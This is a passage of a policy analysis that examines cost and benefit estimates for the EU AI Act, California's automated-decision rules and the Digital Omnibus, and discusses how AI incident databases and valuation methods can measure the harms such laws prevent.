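Five years after the assessment, firms still found it hard to tell whether their systems were high-risk. The Commission published draft guidelines on this with a long list of examples, and Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) reports that the Commission took comments on them until 23 June 2026. The 2021 total excludes the cost of determining whether a system is high-risk, which firms bear even if the system turns out not to be.

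### Later estimates

No one can yet check the forecast against what firms pay, because most of the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. Surveys taken before then, including the one the Commission ran among AI Pact signatories in 2025, can record only firms' preparations and expectations.

The most detailed alternative to the 2021 estimate is another model, by Pellegrino and colleagues at the consultancy Intellera. They imagined an AI provider with 150 employees, €23.2 million in revenue and €3.4 million in spending on AI research and development. When they applied the 2021 estimate's percentages to the firm's whole revenue, compliance cost almost €4 million a year and took up the equivalent of 71 full-time employees, which is hardly plausible in a firm with 50 developers. When they instead added up the software and working time the firm would need, compliance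 cost €301,200 and took up fewer than three employees.

This second result is not far from the Commission's. The firm's research budget would pay for about 20 systems at €170,000 each. If all were high-risk, compliance would cost €120,000 to €140,000 at the Commission's estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 per system, or €180,000 to €290,000 with outside verification. So the Commission's estimate may be reasonable for a well-organised medium-sized firm. Pellegrino and colleagues asked for further research to test their model against real firms.

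*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, estimates the cost of the duties on general-purpose models, for which there was no official estimate. It uses the version of the duties that the Parliament had proposed. It assumes that five employees on San Francisco salaries would spend three months on each model, and that the model would fail its first external evaluation and need a second. Even so, compliance came to only 0.07 to 1.34 per cent of the investment needed to build the model. The share is so much lower than 17 per cent mainly because a fixed amount of testing and paperwork is a much smaller part of the many millions needed to build these models than of €170,000.

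The publications of 2025 and 2026 add little on the cost per system, and industry has been involved in several of them. The Bertelsmann Stiftung commissioned *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), which the German AI Association supported. Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argues in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026) for relieving makers of machinery and medical devices, some of whom are DIGITALEUROPE members. The €31 billion in her headline is more than 60 times the Commission's upper estimate.

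The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, shows how difficult it may be to compare forecast and actual costs even after the duties apply. The European Commission's consultants collected several estimates of what the GDPR cost small and medium-sized firms. A forecast from 2013, five years before the law applied, was €3,000 to €7,200 a year for an average firm. In a 2019 survey, 51 per cent of small businesses reported spending between €1,000 and €50,000, and 18 per cent reported more. In another survey, by a company that sells privacy software, 74 per cent of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than $100,000. The surveys covered different firms and probably different kinds of spending, and their results differ from each other almost as much as they do from the forecast.

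## How a rule's scope drives its cost estimate: California's automated-decision rules

The European Commission's cost total for the AI Act depended on a guess about how many AI systems the law would cover. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) had to make a similar guess when it wrote rules on automated decisions. It published a cost estimate in August 2024 and another after narrowing the rules in May 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the estimated ten-year cost to businesses fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion.

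California requires a standardized regulatory impact assessment for any regulation with an economic impact above $50 million in a year. Unlike the fiscal notes for state bills, it covers costs to businesses and benefits to the public. Economists at a Berkeley consultancy and at California State University, Sacramento wrote the assessment for the automated-decision rules, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024).

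### Four sets of duties

The rules on automated decisions apply to firms that use software to make decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat. These firms must tell people about the software, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how it reached a result. The same package requires annual cybersecurity audits, requires risk assessments before certain uses of personal data, and updates older privacy rules.

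| Part of the rules | First year | Share of first year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.05 billion | 59% | $6.2 billion |
| Automated decisions | $835 million | 24% | $2.5 billion |
| Updates to older privacy rules | $369 million | 11% | $369 million |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | 6% | $625 million |
| Total | $3.46 billion | 100% | $9.7 billion |

For these 2024 estimates, the economists assumed that each later year would cost 15 to 30 per cent as much as the first, except that the updates would cost nothing after the first year. The ten-year column uses the midpoint, 22.5 per cent, which reproduces the official total.

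Audits and updates make up 70 per cent of the first-year cost, and neither is specifically about AI. Some risk assessments concern AI, but counting all of them as AI costs brings the AI share to only 30 per cent. The $3.5 billion total is therefore mostly the cost of cybersecurity audits, and it overstates the cost of California's AI rules.

### Firms, hours and wages

Behnke and colleagues had no list of the firms that California's privacy law covers. They estimated that 24,667 firms had annual revenue above the law's threshold of about $28 million. They added 27,659 smaller firms in data-heavy industries, assuming that every one of them bought, sold or shared the data of at least 100,000 people or households. The total was 52,326 firms. They admitted that the number of smaller firms was probably much too high. If firms with fewer than five employees never handle that much data, the total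 falls to about 31,000.

The economists also had no data on how many of these firms used automated decisions in ways that the rules covered. They calculated the cost for shares of 25, 50 and 100 per cent, then averaged the three results:

Cost = covered firms × share using automated decisions × 300 hours × $91.14

The three results are $358 million, $715 million and $1.43 billion, and their average is $835 million. Averaging them amounts to assuming that 58 per cent of covered firms use automated decisions, but there is no evidence for that figure.

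The 300 hours are the midpoint of four to six hours a day over 60 working days. The economists based this estimate on their understanding of the new duties and on what industry experts had told them about audits and risk assessments. The wage is a California software developer's. The formula gives $169 million with the smaller count of firms, the lowest share and four hours a day, and $1.7 billion with the larger count, a share of 100 per cent and six hours a day.

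The economists relied on industry sources for the cost of audits. They assumed 750 hours at $75 an hour for a firm with revenue below $100 million, or $56,250, and up to 1,250 hours at $290 an hour for the largest firms, or $362,500. They reduced the cost by 30 per cent for firms that already used a recognised security framework.

The estimate for risk assessments is low, at 120 hours and $6,768 per firm, because the economists attributed most of the work to existing law. They wrote that a complete assessment typically takes months and involves several employees.

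The estimate excludes firms without a physical presence in California. A New York lender that uses an algorithm to reject Californian applicants may have to comply with the rules, but its costs are not counted. The economists justified this exclusion by citing the legal requirement to assess effects on California businesses. That is a reasonable reading of the law, but it leaves the total short of the rules' full cost.

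### The narrower rules of 2025

The 2024 draft covered software that made a decision, replaced a human decision-maker or served as a key factor in a human's decision. The final definition covers technology that processes personal information "to replace or substantially replace human decision-making", as quoted in Mondaq's *California Privacy Regulator Approves New CCPA Rules*. A firm whose recruiters look at a software ranking but decide for themselves can now fall outside the rules. The CPPA also dropped the provisions on profiling for behavioural advertising and the words "artificial intelligence", though the rules still affect AI a great deal, according to Goodwin's *California’s New Privacy and Cybersecurity Regulations on Risk Assessments, Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

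The CPPA expected the May 2025 revision to cut the first-year cost by about $2.25 billion, or 64 per cent, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). It expected the cost of the automated-decision rules to fall by 83 per cent, which would cut the original $835 million by $693 million, to $142 million.

The other parts of the package must therefore account for nearly $1.6 billion of the reduction. Risk assessments and updates had been estimated to cost only $576 million together, so at least $980 million came from the audits. The audits contributed more to the reduction than the AI provisions did, although the AI provisions' estimated cost fell by a larger percentage.

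These figures do not show directly whether the cost of the AI provisions fell because they covered fewer firms or because they demanded less work. Under the 2024 formula, if each firm still needed 300 hours, the number of firms using automated decisions would have to fall from about 30,500 to 5,200, or from 58 to 10 per cent of covered firms, to explain the whole fall in cost. If the number of firms stayed the same, the hours per firm would have to fall from 300 to 51.

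The 2024 assessment estimates the savings from one of the changes, as part of a milder option that left out behavioural advertising. The economists assumed that this would exempt 20 per cent of the firms and save $167 million, about a quarter of the $693 million reduction. The rest must come from the narrower definition, lighter duties or other changes in the calculation. CPPA's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, which officials signed in August and September 2025, still gives the total number of covered firms as 52,326. But that figure counts every firm that the package affects in any way, so it can stay the same even if far fewer firms have duties on automated decisions.

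Staggered audit deadlines also lowered the estimate. Firms with annual revenue above $100 million must complete their first audit by April 2028, but smaller ones have until 2029 or 2030. This reduces the first-year cost more than the ten-year cost, which helps explain why the first-year estimate fell by 64 per cent and the ten-year estimate by only 50 per cent. When the CPPA's board discussed the revision, one member asked for more economic analysis of a different deadline for the largest firms, according to IAPP's *CPPA board tees up new consultation on draft ADMT, cybersecurity audit*.

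The board adopted the rules unanimously in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026.

### The benefits come from preventing cybercrime

The final statement puts the benefits at $282 billion over ten years, almost sixty times the cost. None of this comes from the rules on automated decisions. Behnke and colleagues found no data for pricing the benefits of those rules, such as less discrimination in hiring or more control over personal data, and described them in words. The only benefit they priced was a reduction in cybercrime thanks to audits and risk assessments:

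Benefit = reported losses × 5 × 12.6 per cent

The reported losses come from the FBI's records of seven types of cybercrime in California. The economists projected that these losses would rise from $2.4 billion in 2027 to $105.2 billion in 2036. They multiplied the losses by five because the FBI had found that only about 20 per cent of one ransomware group's victims reported the crime. From this they estimated a benefit of $66.3 billion for 2036.

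The California Chamber of Commerce hired two consultants to check these figures. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, found an error in the growth rate. The economists behind the official estimate had divided the total growth from 2016 to 2023 by the number of years, and then compounded the result. For company data breaches this gave 66 per cent a year instead of 30 per cent. Losses from such breaches rose about sixfold in those seven years, but at 66 per cent a year they would have risen 35-fold. The correct rates reduce projected losses for 2036 to $9.2 billion, less than a tenth of the official figure.

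The other two inputs are also weak. Ransomware made up only about 1 per cent of the reported losses in 2023, so it is a poor guide to how many victims of other crimes stay silent. The 12.6 per cent comes from an IBM report, which found that data breaches cost more on average at organisations with a high level of non-compliance but did not show that an audit would have prevented the difference. Genest and Williams add that a study in the assessment's bibliography found no evidence that strong audits led to fewer successful attacks.

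They conclude that the rules would probably cause a substantial net loss, but their correction alone does not show this. If the other two inputs were right, the benefit in 2036 would still be $5.8 billion, against direct costs of less than $0.5 billion that year. Even if only the reported $9.2 billion in losses is counted, audits and risk assessments would break even in 2036 if they prevented 3.7 per cent of those losses. These comparisons leave out the much higher costs of the first year, and nobody in the dispute has measured how much cybercrime an audit prevents.

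The CPPA seems to have kept the disputed growth rate, since its estimate of the benefits in 2037, $111 billion, is 67 per cent higher than the earlier estimate for 2036. The ten-year benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion, although the rules became narrower, because the CPPA moved the ten-year period from 2027–36 to 2028–37, which added 2037. For the years that both estimates cover, the benefits fell by about 7 per cent.

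The economists scaled the benefits by how many firms do an audit or a risk assessment, not by how much work the rules require. In 2024 they therefore estimated identical benefits for the proposal and their stricter option, although the stricter option would cost 83 per cent more in the first year.

The final statement also compares the adopted rules with alternatives, but the comparison is meaningless because the alternatives' benefits still match the 2024 estimates. The "less stringent" alternative costs $7.8 billion, $3 billion more than the adopted rules. The stricter one has benefits of $186 billion, almost $100 billion less than the adopted rules. On these figures, the adopted rules cost the least and have the largest benefits.

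### What the state's reviewers noticed

The California Department of Finance (2024) reviewed the assessment in September 2024 and generally agreed with its method. It asked why the economists called a 5.5 per cent fall in investment "small", and why investment would then rise almost 36 per cent by 2036. It also noticed that they had described a $6 billion rise in tax revenue as a 0.3 per cent increase, which would mean the state collects about $2 trillion a year. The correct figure is 2 to 3 per cent. The department also asked for estimates of job effects by industry.

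The reviewers' letter questioned the late surge in investment but did not mention the cybercrime forecast. The economists had attributed that surge to savings from cybercrime, so the reviewers had questioned a result of the error without finding its cause. The Chamber's consultants found the cause six weeks later, and in this case it helped that their client had an interest in finding faults.

### Objections and replies

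The consultants' objections to the cost estimate are less precise. The consultants point out that the estimate counts wages but leaves out employers' spending on insurance and pensions, which adds 30 per cent or more to wages. The European Commission's default is slightly lower, at 25 per cent. Raising every cost by 30 per cent, except outside auditors' fees, which already cover such spending, adds about $720 million to the first-year estimate.

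The consultants also argue that the largest costs of the AI provisions would come later, when firms have to handle opt-outs and run a human process alongside the automated one. This is a real gap in the economists' estimate, which simply sets later costs at 15 to 30 per cent of the first year's. The consultants do not estimate these costs either. They cite a forecast that AI could raise GDP by 7 per cent and warn that discouraging even a small fraction of its use could cost tens of billions of dollars a year, but they offer no evidence of how much use the rules would discourage.

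Genest and Williams also found that the economists treated risk assessments inconsistently. The economists assumed that firms would lose no revenue from abandoning risky uses of data, because existing law already prohibited those uses, yet they counted large savings from safer behaviour as a benefit of the new rules.

CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency's Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation* overstates the CPPA's cost estimate, giving it as $14 billion over ten years when the official figure is $9.7 billion. The Chamber probably added the first-year cost of $3.5 billion to ten years at $1.0 billion each, but the $1.0 billion is an average that already includes the first year. The CPPA was partly to blame, because its *Major Regulations Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) describes the average as "ongoing" costs.

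Eighteen state legislators made the same mistake in a letter quoted in National Law Review's *CA Legislators Charge That Privacy Agency AI Rulemaking Is Beyond Its Authority*. They also cited the economists' forecast that California would initially lose 98,000 jobs. The economists had also predicted 241,000 additional jobs by 2036, although that figure depends on the faulty cybercrime forecast. One legislator confirmed in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency’s AI Rule* (2025) that the Chamber had drafted the letter.

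The CPPA met some of the business objections by narrowing the rules. When commenters on the revised version still called the definitions too broad, the agency replied in its *FSOR Appendix B* that the definitions were within its authority and served the purposes of the privacy law. Privacy advocates also commented in this second consultation, including EPIC in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025). The CPPA made no further changes in response to either side.

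The economic estimates contained little that privacy advocates could use. The economists put no monetary value on opt-outs, explanations or fairer decisions, so the official figures show the narrower AI provisions saving about $693 million in the first year with no loss to the public.

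## Estimating the savings from loosening the AI Act

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to loosen the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. It expected the changes to save firms €297 million to €433 million a year but put no figure on what the public would lose. California's privacy agency also estimated firms' savings from narrower rules without quantifying the public's losses.

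The calculation is in the staff working document that accompanied the proposal in place of a full impact assessment. The European Commission admits there that most of the Act did not yet apply and that "there are no reliable calculations for compliance costs". Its officials then add up five savings:

| Measure | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Firms no longer have to ensure AI literacy | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
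| High-risk rules start later | 34% × (€100–500 million + €100 million) | €68–204 million |
| The EU takes over some supervision from national authorities | 62 fewer staff × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Small mid-caps write simpler documentation | 1,250 firms × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| Providers need not register systems they consider exempt | 1,485 firms × €100 | €148,500 |

AI literacy makes up three-quarters of the lower estimate of total savings and half of the higher one. The first two measures together account for about 98 per cent of the savings, and the estimates for both start from the same small survey.

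### The AI Pact survey

From 16 to 30 September 2025, officials surveyed signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had volunteered to prepare early for the Act. This was a sensible choice because few other firms had experience of the costs. The multiple-choice survey got 44 responses. Firms chose which sections to answer, so some results come from far fewer firms.

The published percentages are consistent with 43 firms having reported their size: 21 with more than 750 employees, 11 with 10 to 249, and 11 with fewer than ten. No firm had between 250 and 750 employees, the range that includes most small mid-caps. These companies have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm, and one of the five measures was meant to help them.

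The Commission opened its call for evidence on the omnibus on the same day as the survey. Firms that wanted lighter rules therefore had a reason to report high costs.

### €1,000 per firm for AI literacy

In the survey, 54 per cent of respondents said the AI literacy duty had caused them extra costs because they were unsure what it required, even though they already trained their staff. When officials asked how much, 36 per cent chose the bracket up to €10,000 a year, 17 per cent chose €10,000 to €50,000, 3 per cent chose the next bracket, and 8 per cent reported more than €100,000. These percentages are consistent with a total of 36 answers, 13 of which are unaccounted for.

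If those 13 firms had no extra costs and all the others were at the bottom of their brackets, the average would still be about €11,400. Officials used €1,000, arguing that large companies, which have more staff to train, were overrepresented and that firms provide some training without a legal duty. Both are good reasons to go below the survey average, especially as three firms account for most of it. But they would justify €500 or €3,000 just as well, and officials show no calculation that derives €1,000 from the survey.

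€1,000 a year pays for 25 hours of work at €40 an hour, the labour cost officials use elsewhere in the document. On top of the training a firm would have provided anyway, that is two and a half hours per employee in a firm of ten and three minutes per employee in a firm of 500. Most firms are small, so the average could be about right.

The literacy saving is proportional to this guess. It falls to €111 million at €500 per firm and rises to €446 million at €2,000, which is more than the official total for all five measures.

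The number of firms is better supported because it comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, which found that 13.5 per cent of the 1.65 million companies with ten or more employees used AI. However, officials left out smaller companies, although the literacy duty also applied to them. These smaller companies make up 94 per cent of the EU's 26.1 million small and medium-sized firms. If one in twenty of them used AI and spent €100 a year on the duty, the estimated saving would grow by about €123 million.

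Officials also calculate that the saving could reach €1.24 billion by 2030. They assume the EU meets its target of 75 per cent of companies using AI, and again multiply by €1,000.

It also matters what firms would stop paying for. The public would lose nothing if firms spent less on lawyers to find out what "sufficient" literacy meant, but if firms trained their staff less, some employees would have a poorer understanding of the AI systems they use. The calculation does not separate these legal and training costs, although the survey answers suggest that at least part of the total was due to legal uncertainty.

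### Where the 34 per cent comes from

To value the savings from delaying the high-risk rules, officials estimated how much more firms would pay to comply without harmonised technical standards. In the AI Pact survey, 20 per cent of respondents expected their costs to be more than 80 per cent higher without standards. Another 13.33 per cent expected an increase of 50 to 80 per cent, and 26.67 per cent an increase of 20 to 50 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent gave no figure.

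Officials conclude that the average increase is 34 per cent, without showing how they got there. The following calculation gives exactly that result:

(20% × 80) + (13.33% × 65) + (26.67% × 35) + (40% × 0) = 34

To calculate the average increase, the official estimate uses the midpoints of the two closed brackets, the minimum of the open one, and zero for every firm that gave no figure. But firms that could not estimate an increase may still face one. Excluding them raises the average to 57 per cent and the saving from €68–204 million to €113–340 million, so the official estimate is probably too low on this point.

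Officials do not report how many firms answered the question, so the number can only be inferred from the percentages, which fit either 15 answers (three, two, four and six firms) or 30. If there were 15, only nine firms gave a figure. With so few, if one of the three firms in the top bracket had not given a figure, the average would have fallen to 29 per cent and the upper estimate would have fallen by €32 million a year.

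Officials then apply the 34 per cent to the Commission's 2021 estimate of the Act's cost, so any error in that estimate carries over. At one of the Commission's "reality check" discussions in September 2025, a business association put the cost of compliance at €100,000 per high-risk project, while officials cite a maximum of about €10,000 from 2021. The association had an interest in a high figure, but if it was even partly right, working without standards could cost firms several times what officials calculated. In a separate panel of small and medium-sized firms, the few that estimated their total costs under the Act gave figures from €150 to €50,000.

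### One delay counted three times

Officials list the €68–204 million as a saving that recurs every year. But the proposal only postponed the rules, by at most sixteen months for high-risk uses such as recruitment and twelve months for AI in regulated products, after which firms have to comply.

The delay can therefore save the extra cost only once. The total saving would be €91–272 million if all high-risk systems got the full sixteen months, or €68–204 million if they all got twelve.

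The error is larger in the headline figure for the whole digital package, which also covers cookie banners and data rules. The Commission expected the package to save businesses €5.05 billion by 2029. That figure equals three times the upper estimate of all yearly savings, plus the one-off savings, so it includes the yearly €204 million from the delay three times, or €612 million in total. At that yearly rate, even a sixteen-month delay for every system would save only €272 million. By 2029 all the high-risk rules will have applied for months, so the delay will no longer produce savings.

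The saving also depends on the standards being ready in time. The final law has fixed start dates, so if the standards are still missing in December 2027, firms will still pay the extra cost, just later. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, but argues that the EU only gained more time with these changes.

The delay also lets firms put off the ordinary costs of compliance, a gain that officials did not count. The Commission had estimated these costs at €200–600 million a year, including verification. Over sixteen months they could come to up to €800 million, far more than the official saving. But counting this gain would also mean counting the protection that people go without during the delay.

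### The three smaller savings

The figure for small mid-caps contains a mistake. Officials start with 38,000 such companies, of which 41 per cent use AI. They assume that a third of those also develop it and that 10 per cent of the developers have high-risk systems:

38,000 × 41% × ⅓ × 10% ≈ 520 companies

Officials give the number of companies as 1,250, which is roughly the result if the 41 per cent is left out. With 520 companies, the saving is about €1 million instead of €2.5 million. The difference hardly affects the total, but a second reader checking the arithmetic would have found it. The saving of €2,000 per company is also an assumption. Officials took a quarter of the €8,000 listed for documentation and user information in the 2021 figures, and called this conservative.

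At least one news report greatly overstated the estimated saving for smaller firms from simplified documentation. eeNews Europe, an electronics trade publication, put it at €225 million a year. That is almost exactly the sum of the €2.5 million for documentation and the €222.75 million for literacy, which is mostly unrelated to documentation.

Officials assume that national authorities would need 117 people to supervise certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, while the EU's AI Office would need 55. They price everyone at €30 an hour, or €60,000 a year. If AI Office specialists instead cost more than about €128,000 a year each, there would be no saving. Oddly, officials value an hour of entering data in a register at €40, more than an hour of technical supervision.

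That register is the EU database, where providers must also enter the systems they have exempted from the high-risk rules. Officials assume that 1,485 companies each spend two and a half hours on this, at a cost of €100. They count the total of €148,500 as a yearly saving, although a provider registers itself only once and each system only when it is new.

The public and the authorities would have lost the record of which providers had exempted themselves. The Jacques Delors Centre objects that higher enforcement costs could exceed this modest saving. At the Commission's own rate of €30 an hour, the €148,500 saved would pay for 4,950 hours of an official's time, or about 23 working days a year in each of the 27 member states. If authorities needed more time than that to find these systems without a register, the measure would cost more than it saved.

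### What the total leaves out

The only cost in the five calculations is the AI Office's staff. Officials write that they could not always quantify firms' costs of adapting to the changes, but that these should be limited. The Delors Centre points out that, under the Commission's own toolbox, officials should assess benefits and indirect costs whenever they estimate savings, so that cutting costs does not reduce what the rules achieve. The Centre also doubts that governments could take over promoting AI literacy without spending money. If each of the 27 governments spent €1 million a year on training materials and courses, this would offset 12 per cent of the literacy saving.

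Officials also put no number on the harm that the delay could do to fundamental rights.

The estimate also omits some savings. The proposal let all small and medium-sized providers set up a simplified quality management system, an option the Act had reserved for firms with fewer than ten employees. Officials estimate that this would help about 7,000 companies but not how much they would save. The Commission had left these systems out of its 2021 total, so officials had no published cost from which to calculate a saving. If a full system cost €85,000 to set up and the simpler version saved each company a tenth of that, the one-off saving would be about €60 million, far more than the three smaller measures save in a year.

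Officials' description of all five items as administrative cost savings is also questionable. Under the Commission's own definitions, administrative costs do not include having a product tested for a certificate or most of the work of making a system more accurate or secure, so much of the saving from the delay belongs in a different category. That saving also does not recur, whereas the Commission's goal is to cut recurring administrative costs by €37.5 billion by the end of its term.

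### The Commission's defence

The Commission presents its figures as initial estimates and expects the true benefit to be higher, because it could not price several measures. Its main argument for the delay, which does not depend on the 34 per cent, is that applying the rules without standards or certifiers might be practically impossible or extremely costly. The European standards bodies missed their deadline of 31 August 2025, and many governments had not named the authorities that approve certifiers. Firms may comply without standards, but those that follow them are legally presumed to meet the requirements, and some can then check their own systems instead of paying an outside body.

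The Commission worries that firms could not comply at all and would have to keep products off the market. This is a strong argument for the delay, and the consultations support it. Companies that develop AI most often named the lack of standards, guidance and similar tools as their main obstacle. But the savings estimate leaves this risk out, because it assumes that every firm complies on time and pays a third more. Officials could have estimated how many products needed an outside certifier and how much revenue was at stake. That estimate would also have been rough, but it would have addressed the reason for the delay.

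The European Parliament and Council accepted the argument in July 2026 and wrote in the law's preamble that the burden was "heavier than expected" because standards and authorities were late. They did not adopt all of the proposed savings. They kept the register, which they consider crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, and a softer AI literacy duty that does not require any particular level of literacy.

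The softer literacy duty may still save firms money, since much of their complaint was that they didn't know what level of literacy was sufficient. But the Commission's calculation can't be used to estimate how much, because the Commission assumed that the duty would disappear. Without the savings from literacy and registration, the official total falls to €74–210 million a year, and all but about €6 million of that comes from the delay.

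## Valuing the harm that a law prevents

The AI Act began with the same imbalance as the Digital Omnibus, with euro figures for firms and none for the public. The draft impact assessment of 2021 contained a table of benefits, which the Regulatory Scrutiny Board attached to its opinion:

| Benefit of the AI Act | Who gains | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights | Citizens | Not quantifiable |
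| Higher trust and legal certainty in AI | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
| Higher uptake of AI | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
| More beneficial applications | Citizens | Not quantifiable |

A second table lists the costs, many of them in euros.

Officials defined "not quantifiable" as impossible to calculate, and gave the economic value of avoiding infringements of fundamental rights as an example. They defined "not directly quantifiable" as possible to calculate in theory, with much more data or many assumptions. But they had accepted many assumptions when they estimated costs, such as a price of €170,000 for an average AI system, so a shortage of data can't be the whole reason why only the costs have figures.

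The first row also combines harm to rights with harm to safety. American agencies routinely put a value on lives when they write safety rules, so officials could at least have tried to value the harm to safety.

In its final assessment, the European Commission rated its options from "0" (no better than the baseline) to "+++" (much better). It called its preferred option cost effective and wrote that a "strong positive impact" makes up for the costs of the mandatory rules. Nobody can check that claim, because the Commission put numbers on the costs but not the benefits. In both of its opinions on the draft, the Board asked for better cost figures but not for an estimate of benefits.

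### Why harm is hard to count

Some of the harms that worry legislators most are rare. If a type of accident happens once every ten years on average, there is a 61 per cent chance that five years of records will contain no case, so the absence of cases does not prove safety.

It is also hard to establish whether AI caused a harm. Several families have sued chatbot companies after a relative's suicide, alleging that the chatbot contributed to it, but nobody can observe what the person would have done without the chatbot. Recruitment software has to be compared with human recruiters, who also discriminate. A law's benefit is only the harm it prevents, which is smaller than the total harm in which AI played a part.

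Harm to people's rights is also hard to value, and better data would not solve this problem. If software wrongly rejects a job applicant, economists can estimate the lost wages, but the applicant has also lost equal treatment, which has no market price.

Researchers don't agree on what to count as an AI "incident". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

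### What the incident databases can show

The best-known source is the AI Incident Database, whose editors collect news reports and merge those about the same event into one entry. It contained 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). By May 2026 it had 6,173 reports, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk by McGregor, who heads the organisation behind the database.

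The yearly counts are rising fast. Stanford University's AI Index gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, as the security firm RockCyber reports. This is a rise of 55 per cent, but a count of reported incidents is the product of three things:

Reported incidents = use of AI × harm per use × share of harms that someone reports

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that raw incident counts combine the amount of AI use, the risk of each use and the amount of press coverage. The total can rise because more people use AI or because journalists write more about it, even if each use has become safer.

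The count also depends on where the editors search. They added 109 incidents from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, 36 per cent more. But Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that he had been searching news from the Balkans for cases the database had missed, and the later batch includes a cluster of reports from Kosovo. Many of the new entries describe older events, so counts for past years keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns.

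The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor that also draws on the news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. This shows what the media pay attention to but is a poor way to count victims. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

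Databases built from media reports over-represent sudden, visible harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that subtle persuasion or dependency on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, expects journalists to cover individual incidents less as AI becomes routine, so the share of incidents that goes unreported could grow.

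A specialised collection has the same problems. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) covers failures of AI agents, and its largest block of entries comes from a single research site. It states that none of its counts is an estimate of how often such failures happen.

Research on chatbots and self-harm shows how large the gap between recorded and estimated cases can be. Mengesha and colleagues studied how many conversations with American users about suicide or self-harm contained a reply that encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. To make their own estimate, the researchers took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, applied it to the estimated number of American chatbot users, and multiplied the result by the share of bad replies in OpenAI's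 tests.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |

The number of database entries rose sixfold while the share of bad replies fell by almost half. The total number of bad replies still grew because use tripled. These estimates are rough because they extend one company's figures to all chatbots, and Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59 per cent probability that harm per conversation really fell while use rose. But even if the estimates are ten times too high, the database contains only a tiny fraction of the cases.

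None of these sources shows what the harm cost. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 incidents to the risks that listed companies disclose to American investors, but could not observe whether an incident cost the company anything. A company's costs would also leave out most of what the victims lost.

Mandatory reporting will be of limited help. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but no authority has to combine or publish them. The laws in California and New York cover only a few developers and the most serious events, and don't require public disclosure either. For now, an impact assessment can use the databases to show that a type of harm exists and to set a minimum for its size.

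### Four methods and their limits

Expected harm avoided is the most direct method:

Benefit = number of uses × harm per use × share of harm the law prevents × value of one harm

If a law had prevented a tenth of the bad chatbot replies in 2025, it would have prevented 400,000 of them. Most bad replies did no lasting damage and a few may have contributed to a death, but nobody knows how many. At an average harm of $10 per reply, the benefit would be $4 million, and at $1,000 it would be $400 million. The share of bad replies that a law would prevent is just as uncertain before anyone has tried the law.

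For deaths, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay to reduce small risks:

Value of a statistical life = payment ÷ reduction in the risk of death

If people will pay $100 each to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, then 100,000 people together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use values of about $10 million or more, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). The AI Act is estimated to cost €200 million to €600 million a year, including verification. At €10 million per life, preventing 20 to 60 deaths a year would justify that cost, even if the Act had no other benefits. This method is well established for road safety and pollution, but it does not help to value the harm of a wrongful arrest or a rejected loan.

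Surveys of willingness to pay can in principle cover any benefit, including rights:

Benefit = average amount people say they would pay × number of people

The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, so the AI Act would break even if each were willing to pay between €0.44 and €1.33 a year for it. A survey can hardly settle whether they are, because many people would agree to €2 a year for almost anything that sounds worthwhile, especially when nobody will collect the money. Richer people can also offer more, and someone who has never faced discrimination may see little reason to pay for protection against it.

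Break-even analysis works backwards from the cost, as in the example of the reporting duty:

Number of harms the law must prevent = cost of the law ÷ value of one harm

Officials still need a value for one harm, but they don't have to predict how many the law will prevent.

### A break-even calculation for the AI Act

The values in this table are invented for illustration. The middle one, €10,000, is the pay an applicant would lose if a wrongful rejection delayed their starting a €2,500-a-month job by four months.

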